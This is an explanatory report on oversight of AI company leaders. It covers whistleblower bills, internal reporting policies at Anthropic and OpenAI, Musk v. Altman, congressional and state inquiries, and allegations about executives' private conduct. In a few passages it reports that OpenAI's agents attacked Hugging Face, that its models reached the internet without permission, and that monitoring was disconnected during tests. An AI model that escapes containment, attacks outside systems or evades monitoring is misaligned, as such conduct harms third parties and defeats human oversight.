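The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection beyond California and to contractors, whom SB 53 omits. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says the bill covers breaches of the law and failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill would suit the engineer better than SB 53 does because it would not require showing that more than 50 people might be hurt.

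The bill had not become law by December 2026. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session where members amend and vote on a bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reported on 26 November.

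Both versions expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to introduce them again. Their prospects may improve because Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and Ted Lieu, who co-sponsors the House version, is joining the party's House leadership. But the bill has support from both parties and still has not passed after 18 months, so lack of opposition to the idea is evidently not enough.

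### How the companies' own channels would handle the case

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. The law leaves most other details to the company, including who reads the report first.

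In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX, according to AIWI. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI considered a first among leading AI developers. The policy does not cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic handles under separate rules that it had not published at the time.

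The engineer's report would fit this channel if the test was part of the scaling policy, but the recipients are not fully independent. Kaplan is a co-founder with about as much money at stake as Dario Amodei, and Daniela Amodei, the president, is Dario's sister. Either might handle the report scrupulously, and Daniela, as chair of the board, would be one of the people her brother had misled. An engineer whose career was at risk could still reasonably hesitate to report to them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a more independent recipient, but AIWI's account doesn't mention a way to report to it.

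OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader and gives two routes for reporting concerns. Under the first, for misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. This works for reports about most employees, but a chief executive's only manager is the board, and OpenAI "may" notify the board's audit committee but the policy does not require it to.

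The second route is for AI safety concerns. OpenAI's compliance team asks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, which is close to the engineer's complaint that the directors did not have enough. The team can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. But OpenAI does not treat this process as a formal investigation, and compliance staff could decide that the board had already dealt with the issue properly and never learn that somebody had misled it.

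OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy does not explain what happens when a report concerns the chief executive. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists this among the policy's gaps, along with the lack of an appeal or a direct route to the safety committee. AIWI still called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI developer had published. The 2024 version relied heavily on OpenAI's legal team, whose job is to defend the company, but the revision gave compliance staff the central role. An engineer who doubts that compliance staff would challenge Altman can go to the California attorney general's hotline. According to the policy, the hotline also takes reports about breaches of fiduciary duty, and misleading a board could be such a breach.

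xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by January 2026, according to AIWI, so outsiders cannot test them on the same case. The AI safety advocate Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, has praised Google for being more open about its policy, Fortune (2025) reports. Google may have told the institute more than it told the public. In Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, although single items could earn 10. Meta averaged 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave these scores before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, but they suggest that publishing a policy and having a good one are different things.

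OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosures, including media leaks, as misconduct that colleagues should report. According to its appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure if an employee has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. An engineer in Dublin might therefore have legal protection for giving a journalist information that a colleague in San Francisco could be fired for sharing.

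## How courts, public officials, journalists and watchdog groups obtain information

A court, or an official who can issue a subpoena (an order to produce documents or testify), can make a company hand over a document, so no employee has to take the personal risk of leaking it to a journalist. Journalists and watchdog groups cannot compel anyone, so they depend on people who are willing to talk and on records that others have already made public.

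| | What they can compel | What they must make public | Usual motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties to a lawsuit** | Documents and sworn testimony relevant to the claims | The evidence they use at trial, unless the judge seals it | Winning the case |
| **Congressional committees** | Documents and testimony, if they issue a subpoena | Nothing | Writing laws, getting attention, helping their party |
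| **State attorneys general** | Documents and testimony, by subpoena or in a lawsuit | What they file in open court | Protecting residents and charitable assets, and often re-election |
| **Journalists** | Nothing | Nothing, and they often keep their sources secret | Readers and reputation |
| **Watchdog groups** | Nothing | Their own tax returns, if they are nonprofits | Their cause, and the donors who pay for it |

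### Discovery in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued the company in August 2024 after withdrawing an earlier suit. The case went to trial in April 2026. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and OpenAI's return to nonprofit status. His complaint also alleged that Altman had steered OpenAI towards companies Altman partly owned, such as Helion. That allegation made Altman's investments relevant to the case, so Musk's lawyers could ask about them.

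In discovery, which takes place mostly before trial, each side in a lawsuit can compel documents and sworn testimony from the other. If one side refuses a request, a judge decides. In July 2025, for example, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's dismissal. Most of the material exchanged stays confidential. The public sees a document only if one side attaches it to a court filing or shows it at trial, so Musk's lawyers probably read far more about OpenAI than they made public.

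Even so, the case revealed much that no rule had required OpenAI's leaders to publish. This included the value of Altman's stakes in nine companies that dealt with OpenAI, and Mira Murati's sworn account of what Altman told her about a safety review. Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private diary, in which he asked himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the diary out of context.

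The trial also revealed that Brockman owned a percentage of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman. This makes Altman's recusals less reassuring, because when he steps out of a decision about a supplier, the next most senior executive may have an interest in the same company. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, as Altman and Brockman did, and that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. The campaigners call all this "a pattern of self-dealing", but shareholdings alone don't show that anyone got OpenAI to accept a bad deal.

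### A verdict about dates

On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, The Free Press Journal reports. Counted back from August 2024, these limits meant the harm had to occur after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. For a third claim, against Microsoft, the cut-off was November 2021 because Musk added the company to the case in November 2024. The jurors found that any harm to him came before these dates, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

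The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so they never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust. Musk has said he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeals court normally works from the existing record, so new facts would emerge only if it sent the case back for another trial.

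The public therefore has sworn testimony about Altman's conduct, but no court has said whether it is credible. Anyone who says the verdict cleared Altman, or that the testimony proved misconduct, is claiming something the court did not decide.

OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that the suit was a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Altman's shareholdings are real whatever Musk's motive was, and Altman had the chance to explain them under oath. The motive mainly affected which questions came up. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence that OpenAI's leaders were greedy or dishonest, so they had little reason to bring out facts in Altman's favour or to ask about practices that xAI shared.

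OpenAI's lawyers could question Musk in return, and the company maintained that he had supported a for-profit conversion and asked for sole control of it. Neither side had much reason to examine anyone else. The case revealed little about Anthropic, though Ilya Sutskever did testify that OpenAI's directors had discussed merging with it just after they dismissed Altman. No one with Musk's wealth and a similar grievance has sued Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis, so the public knows less about them, but that is not evidence that they have less to disclose.

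### Letters from Congress

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, said the committee was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which they hold shares. He set a deadline of 22 May for two things:

- a briefing by OpenAI's chief legal officer, or another officer who oversaw the audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest
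- all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee, and all of OpenAI's current and past conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers

Comer requested documents and a briefing, although the committee could have issued a subpoena. He did not ask Altman to testify. The documents would have contained much of what outsiders want to know about OpenAI's policy, but neither the committee nor OpenAI appears to have published a reply. OpenAI may have briefed the committee privately, since the committee has no duty to publish what it receives.

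The letter contains almost no evidence of its own. Eight of its nine footnotes cite news outlets, including five that cite the same April Wall Street Journal article, and the ninth cites the rules of the House. The attorneys general who wrote to the SEC four days later also relied on the Journal's reporting, so the two letters largely repeat the article's findings against Altman rather than independently confirming them.

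Members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. OpenAI replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar wrote in a follow-up letter that important questions "remain unanswered". One was how often OpenAI's models had got onto the internet without permission. Another, which bears directly on what the company's leaders allowed, was whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

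At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again, this time about safety researchers OpenAI had fired. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists. He was free to ignore the letter, but he may not be free to ignore later requests once Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power in January 2027. Comer's inquiry ends with the old Congress unless the new chairman takes it up.

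A Senate inquiry comes closer to judging a decision by OpenAI's leaders. On 9 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley called the company's decision to keep testing after it detected rogue behaviour "reckless", and asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

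### The attorneys general's letter to the SEC

On 12 May 2026, the day Altman testified, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings especially closely if the company went public. They argued that once OpenAI joined the main stock indices, state pension funds that track them would be "forced buyers" of its shares, according to the letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). Public employees would then bear part of the cost if Altman favoured his own companies. The attorneys general also wanted the SEC to find out more about his dismissal in 2023 and OpenAI's safeguards against conflicts of interest.

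Ten attorneys general signed the request for the SEC to review OpenAI, although the Journal's article, as carried by Hindustan Times, names only those of Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists those six states and Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma. Montana Public Radio (2026) reports that nine others joined Montana's Austin Knudsen, who led the group.

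The letter has had no publicly visible result, because OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. The attorneys general could not order the SEC to act, and the agency has brought fewer cases against Wall Street under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.

State attorneys general have stronger powers over companies than over federal agencies. Alabama's attorney general, who had signed the letter, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). Florida had already sued both OpenAI and Altman personally in June, alleging that the company hid ChatGPT's risks from users. The suit followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police, PBS News reports. If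 the case goes ahead, Florida's lawyers could question Altman under oath, as Musk's lawyers did, but Florida, unlike Musk, does not compete with him.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have had more effect on OpenAI's leaders than any other public officials. Before restructuring its business in October 2025, OpenAI needed to know that they would not object, and they used this as leverage in negotiations. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year with her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

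Besides giving the foundation's safety committee the power to halt a release, the agreements include several terms that bear on leaders' interests and conduct. The fullest version is the memorandum signed for the California Attorney General (2025):

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.
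- OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies.
- The safety committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their fiduciary duties.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company.

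The first of these is much stricter than ordinary Delaware law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. An OpenAI director who voted to release a model early to please investors would break the company's charter. The words "any other interest" seem broad enough to cover Altman's stake in an energy company too. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because a director can nearly always give a reason that mentions the mission.

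The term on conflicts of interest is weaker. The memorandum does not define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish its policies, and the company's board decides whether its own directors are independent. Most of the new information goes to the authorities. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year, which gives the office at least six chances a year to ask privately about Altman's investments.

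Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). An outsider would find it difficult to prove him wrong, because if the foundation's directors had overruled Altman, they would probably have done so in private.

California can still enforce the deal. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object provided that the information OpenAI gave his office was accurate and left out nothing material. He can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. This gives OpenAI's leaders a legal reason to be candid with his office that they do not have with the public.

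### Are the inquiries partisan?

Comer and all ten attorneys general who wrote to the SEC are Republicans, and Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration. *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing*, from the strongly anti-Trump outlet Raw Story, accuses Republicans of pursuing Altman while refusing to look into a $500 million investment linked to the Trump family. The Republicans also seem to have been less interested in Musk, although SpaceX was about to list its shares too and the argument about state pensions applied equally to it. Bloomberg Law mentions a similar request to the SEC about SpaceX, but from an investor group.

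Party loyalty is not a complete explanation, because Altman was also on good terms with the Trump administration. He gave $1 million to the president's inauguration fund and has generally supported Republican efforts to write AI rules that suit the industry. Jennings and Bonta are Democrats and began examining OpenAI well before Comer did. Since the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties have been demanding answers from OpenAI.

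Critics can fairly accuse officials of partisanship in choosing whom to investigate, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the officials' questions, which rest on press reports and court evidence that anyone can check. Comer's request for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies would have been just as reasonable from a Democrat, and sending the same request to SpaceX would also be reasonable.

### Journalists and The OpenAI Files

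Journalists can't force anyone to answer questions, but they often report on a matter before officials look into it. The Journal reported the $500 million Helion proposal before any official asked about it. Reporters can also promise to keep a source's identity secret, which a court generally cannot do for a witness at trial. As a result, readers usually have to trust a journalist's judgment of people they can't identify.

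Watchdog groups mostly collect and organise what others have found. Two nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files" on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring. They drew on more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Their main findings were that OpenAI had tried to silence critics through its exit agreements, had broken several safety commitments and had put product launches ahead of responsible development. They also said that some directors overseeing the restructuring had significant potential conflicts of interest.

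Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, points out that much of the material in the OpenAI Files was already public. The compilers used lawsuits, news articles, open letters and social media posts. Collecting these is useful because a pattern is hard to see in articles published months apart. But the 200 sources are not all independent, and many accounts of Altman's dismissal probably go back to the same few people. The Tech Oversight Project's director said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members", but it could show only that several people had accused him of this. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

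The groups wanted OpenAI to keep its caps on investors' profits and put its mission first. OpenAI removed the caps anyway. It had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company a month before the groups published, so they can't claim much credit for that. The rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions is close to what the groups asked for, though the attorneys general had been working on the restructuring since 2024.

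### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Discovery also let OpenAI demand information from people who had criticised it. In 2025 its lawyers used the Musk case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, NBC News reported that October. They included the Midas Project and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in the evening with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

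Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. A company can legitimately try to find out whether a rival is secretly paying its critics, and subpoenas are routine in large lawsuits. But both groups said they had received no money from Musk, and a list of every journalist a watchdog has talked to has little to do with its funding. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

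A subpoena can discourage criticism even if the company never enforces it. A small group has to pay a lawyer to respond, and former employees may stop confiding in people whose messages OpenAI could read. Watchdogs would then lose one of their few sources besides published articles.

### Two indices that mostly leave leaders out

Two well-known scorecards compare AI companies, but neither rates conflicts of interest. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. The governance grade depends on a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, but not on its chief executive's financial holdings or whether colleagues trust the chief executive. The item closest to leaders' conduct is how openly a company and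 its leaders talk about extreme risks. The institute also has a link to a rival of those two companies, since Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, had 100 indicators in its December 2025 edition, and companies met about 40 of them on average. The indicators cover training data, computing power, models and how people use them, but not leaders' interests. Publishing a conflict-of-interest policy would therefore not raise a company's score.

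### Where the main revelations came from

The table below lists the most important facts about leaders' interests and decisions, along with the channel that first made each one public. It omits Congress because congressional letters have not yet produced a published answer on either subject, and The OpenAI Files because they mostly gathered earlier reports. The entries on Anthropic's shares, SpaceX and Reddit came from legally required disclosures. Nearly everything about OpenAI came from journalists or Musk's lawsuit.

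| What the public learned | When | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund** | February 2024 | Journalists |
| **Altman held a large stake in Reddit** | 2024 | Filings for Reddit's stock-market listing |
| **OpenAI's exit agreements threatened vested shares** | May 2024 | Former employees and documents, through Vox |
| **OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly got far less computing power than promised** | May 2024 | Insiders, through Fortune |
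| **Anthropic had hired its president's husband** | February 2025 | Journalists, after he updated his LinkedIn profile |
| **Altman allegedly misled Murati about a safety review** | March 2025 | Journalists, then her sworn testimony in May 2026 |
| **OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety** | October 2025 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| **Altman reportedly proposed that OpenAI put $500 million into Helion** | April 2026 | Unnamed sources, through The Wall Street Journal |
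| **The review of Altman's dismissal reportedly produced no written report** | April 2026 | The New Yorker |
| **Altman's stakes in nine companies that dealt with OpenAI were worth over $2 billion** | May 2026 | Evidence in Musk's lawsuit |
| **SpaceX spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Tesla's products** | 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus |
| **OpenAI executives rejected staff warnings about monitoring** | September 2026 | Internal messages, through The New York Times |
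| **Each Anthropic founder owned about 240 million shares** | October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus |

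## Allegations about leaders' private conduct

Lawsuits and news reports also contain allegations about what company leaders do outside work. Much of this is nobody else's business. But someone who deceives or mistreats people in private may do the same as a chief executive, and directors who refuse to look at anything private could miss that risk.

### Relevance and evidence

Two tests help to decide when an allegation about private conduct is the public's business. One is whether it is relevant to the leader's role, which it is if it bears on any of these:

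- **Safety**: the conduct could impair decisions that other people's lives depend on.
- **Honesty**: the leader has lied about it to directors, investors or officials.
- **Abuse of power**: the leader has exploited someone weaker, such as an employee.
- **Legal exposure**: it could cost the leader his job, or cost the company a contract or a large sum.

The other test is the strength of the evidence. Admissions, documents and court findings count for most. Sworn testimony counts for more than an unnamed person's account, especially if the other side could challenge the testimony. Additional articles that rely on the same source add little evidence.

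The amount of evidence needed to raise an allegation depends on who will hear it. Directors can ask a chief executive about a single anonymous complaint, because a private question does little damage if the complaint is false. A newspaper needs much more evidence before it publishes the complaint, because a later correction won't make readers forget it.

### Steve Easterbrook at McDonald's

The facts are clearest in a case from outside the AI industry. In November 2019 McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, for a relationship with an employee that broke company policy. The company classed the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep more than $40 million in share awards, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Charged McDonald’s For Public Disclosure Violations* (2023).

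In July 2020 an internal investigation found that Easterbrook had not disclosed improper relationships with other employees. McDonald's sued him in Delaware. He settled in 2021 by returning $105 million in cash and shares, according to Compliance Chief 360's *McDonald’s Avoids SEC Penalty with Compensation Clawback Deal*.

The case passes both tests. Easterbrook had power over the employees and hid the relationships from the company that was investigating him. The evidence included the company's own records, and he apologised when he settled.

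In January 2023 the SEC (2023) found that he had misled investors about his departure. He paid a $400,000 penalty and accepted a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director, without admitting or denying the findings. The company's lawsuit cost him far more than the penalty, which was about one per cent of the share awards he had originally kept.

The SEC also found that McDonald's had broken disclosure rules by not telling shareholders that it had used discretion in treating Easterbrook's dismissal as without cause. The violation was not a failure to publish details of his private life. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges McDonald's and Former CEO in Connection With Disclosures* (2023) places the omission in the company's proxy statement. Vinson & Elkins' *Not Lovin' It* explains that the SEC relied on Item 402, its rule on executive pay. McDonald's paid no fine, partly because it had cooperated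 and recovered the money.

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the order against McDonald's applied the pay rules too broadly, according to Baker Botts' *SEC Charges Former McDonald's CEO with Securities Act and Exchange Act Violations*. The SEC now wants to shorten those rules, so it might not bring the same case again.

The pay rules would also reveal less about some AI companies than others. If OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it would have little pay to explain, far less than a company that dismissed an executive with large unvested share awards like those Anthropic's leaders hold.

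In the same month, a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, ruled that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight, as directors do. They must gather information about the part of the business they run and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. An officer breaches this duty only by acting in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring a problem. The ruling came in a lawsuit by McDonald's shareholders, who alleged that David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at the company, ignored signs of sexual harassment there. Laster dismissed the case that March without deciding whether the allegations were true.

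OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so the ruling applies to their officers. A head of human resources who learned that the chief executive was harassing staff and deliberately kept it from the board could breach the duty. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, whose courts need not follow the ruling. Even in Delaware, the duty is to inform people inside the company, so the public may not find out.

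### The lawsuit by Sam Altman's sister

In January 2025 Ann Altman sued her brother Sam in a federal court in Missouri. She alleges that he sexually abused her between 1997 and 2006, when she was a child. He denies it. In a joint statement with their mother and two brothers, he called her claims "utterly untrue", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman denies sexual abuse allegations made by his sister*. No court has decided whether the allegation is true.

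Altman countersued for defamation in March 2025. His lawyers also claimed that his sister had sued to pressure him for money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sister’s abuse claims against him dismissed for now*.

On 20 March 2026 Judge Zachary Bluestone ruled that Annie Altman had brought her original claims against her brother too late, but he let her revise them to use a Missouri law on childhood sexual abuse. He also allowed Sam Altman's counterclaims to proceed. He did not decide whose account was true, because at that stage a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the facts alleged were true. In his order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sam Altman's Defamation and Abuse of Process Case Against Sister* (2026), he wrote that a jury could find her statements false but "might also conclude that Annie's statements were true".

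*Altman v Altman* (Osborne-Crowley, 2026) reports that the judge let the revised case go ahead in August and that Altman answered questions under oath for eight hours on 21 September. The article, published on 29 October, was the first to reveal the deposition.

Bluestone had already dismissed the case on 20 October because Ann Altman had not attended an independent medical examination, according to KSL's *US judge dismisses Sam Altman's sister's sexual abuse lawsuit*. The judge wrote that Ann Altman had been uncooperative despite accommodations and several opportunities, and had neglected other duties to provide evidence. Osborne-Crowley reports that she could not fly to Boston for the examination. The judge dismissed the claims "with prejudice", which generally prevents her from filing them again, according to Radio Generation's *Court throws out sexual abuse lawsuit against OpenAI CEO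 Sam Altman*.

The judge dismissed the lawsuit without ruling on its merits. Engadget's *Judge tosses sexual abuse lawsuit from Sam Altman's sister* adds that the judge reportedly let Altman withdraw his defamation claim on the same day, so neither his sister's allegation nor his claim has gone to trial. She could appeal, but no news outlet appears to have reported that she has.

The allegation is only indirectly relevant to Altman's role. The period it covers ended about nine years before OpenAI existed, and it does not concern how he tests or releases models. But it is serious enough that he could have lost his job after a finding against him, and many people would have questioned whether he should hold power over others. The public evidence consists of an accusation by a named person and a denial by Altman and his family. Outsiders have good reason to know that the case existed and how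 it ended, but they cannot determine from the filing or the dismissal whether the accusation is true.

### What OpenAI would have to say about the case

Disclosure law requires very little in a case like this, whether the company is private or about to list its shares.

| | What it must tell the public | What could require or prompt it to say more |
|---|---|---|
| **Private company** | Nothing | An investor or insurer asks about lawsuits before signing a contract |
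| **Board** | Nothing | The directors act on the allegation, for example by dismissing the chief executive |
| **Prospectus** | Nothing in the section on leaders' legal history, because the SEC's list leaves out private lawsuits of this kind | The case threatens the business, or the company pays for the chief executive's defence |

A careful board would still have asked Altman about the accusation, which his sister had been making publicly since 2021. It would have wanted to know whether anyone at OpenAI had made a similar complaint, who was paying his lawyers and who would run the company if he had to leave. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether its directors asked him.

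A prospectus also has to describe material risks. US courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely it is against how much harm it would do. A lawsuit that might remove an important chief executive could therefore be material even if he would probably win. The October dismissal makes his removal much less likely, so OpenAI would have a stronger argument for leaving the case out of a prospectus now than it had in the summer.

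### Reports of Elon Musk's drug use

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that Musk had used LSD, cocaine, ecstasy and psychedelic mushrooms, often at private parties. It cited people who said they had seen the drug use or knew about it, and reported that some Tesla and SpaceX directors were worried. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, replied that SpaceX tested him regularly and at random, and that he had never failed a test.

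In May 2025 the New York Times reported that Musk had often taken ketamine, along with other drugs, during the 2024 presidential campaign. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that doctors also prescribe for depression. Musk wrote that he was "NOT taking drugs" and accused the newspaper of lying. He said he had tried prescription ketamine "a few years ago" and had not taken it since. In a March 2024 interview, however, he had said he took a small amount about every other week. Either account may have been imprecise.

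These reports are more clearly relevant to Musk's job than the lawsuit is to Altman's. SpaceX flies astronauts, works for the military and owns xAI, so people could be hurt if drugs impaired his judgment. Musk has confirmed that he took prescribed ketamine, which is legal, but the reports of illegal drug use rest mainly on unnamed sources. His negative tests do not rule out illegal use, because many drugs leave the urine within days and the Times reported that he had advance warning of SpaceX's tests. The reports give directors and officials reason to ask questions, but the evidence is too weak for an outsider to treat illegal use as a fact.

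Federal contracting rules give officials a reason to take an interest in leaders' drug use, though the general rules are fairly weak. The Drug-Free Workplace Act of 1988 requires many federal contractors to ban illegal drugs at work and report employees' convictions for workplace drug offences. It does not require drug tests and would not normally cover an executive's drug use at a party. NASA has asked for more in Musk's case. He said that after he smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018, he agreed to three years of random testing at the agency's request, and that the tests found no drugs or alcohol.

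Security clearance rules cover private conduct. Federal agencies may not grant a clearance to a current user of illegal drugs, and applicants must answer questions about past use. Musk has held a top-secret clearance. In December 2024 the Journal reported that SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking a higher level of access for him, partly because he would have to answer questions about drugs. If this is correct, the reports of his drug use have had a practical effect, since he cannot oversee some of SpaceX's most secret work.

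Clearance files are confidential, so shareholders do not benefit from these checks. The SEC's list would cover a drug conviction or a pending criminal case, but not a newspaper report. Worried directors at SpaceX also have little power over Musk, who could replace them.

### The case for reticence

Publishing an allegation about a leader can also expose people who never sought attention. The Altman family said they had stayed silent out of respect for Ann Altman's privacy and their own. Her lawsuit then made her health a subject of court orders and news reports. The employees involved with Easterbrook had a strong interest in privacy, and investors did not need their names to judge how McDonald's had handled his pay.

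False allegations are also hard to correct. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A leader could therefore show that an accusation was false and still lose. This standard gives journalists more freedom to report on powerful people, but it may leave an innocent person with no remedy except a public denial.

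Competitors may also exploit private allegations, since companies competing for so much money have an obvious reason to spread damaging stories about each other's leaders. Altman's rivals spread the rumours about his private life that The New Yorker rejected. OpenAI has also accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" that used press statements, social media posts, legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (Sophia, 2025) reports that a judge allowed that claim to proceed in August 2025. The claim concerned Musk's conduct towards the company, not the Altman family's dispute, and the ruling did not establish that it was true.

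### The case against silence

The McDonald's case is good evidence that a board can settle too quickly. The company's directors let Easterbrook leave with more than $40 million. The company discovered his other relationships only eight months later, although some of the evidence had been on its own email servers. The directors may have wanted a quick departure, but a more thorough search in 2019 could have prevented a lawsuit.

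The evidence about Musk's boards is weaker. In February 2024 the Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported that some current and former directors of his companies had taken drugs with him, and that some felt he expected them to. Musk's lawyer had disputed the newspaper's earlier report. If the account is accurate, those directors were poorly placed to question him about drugs.

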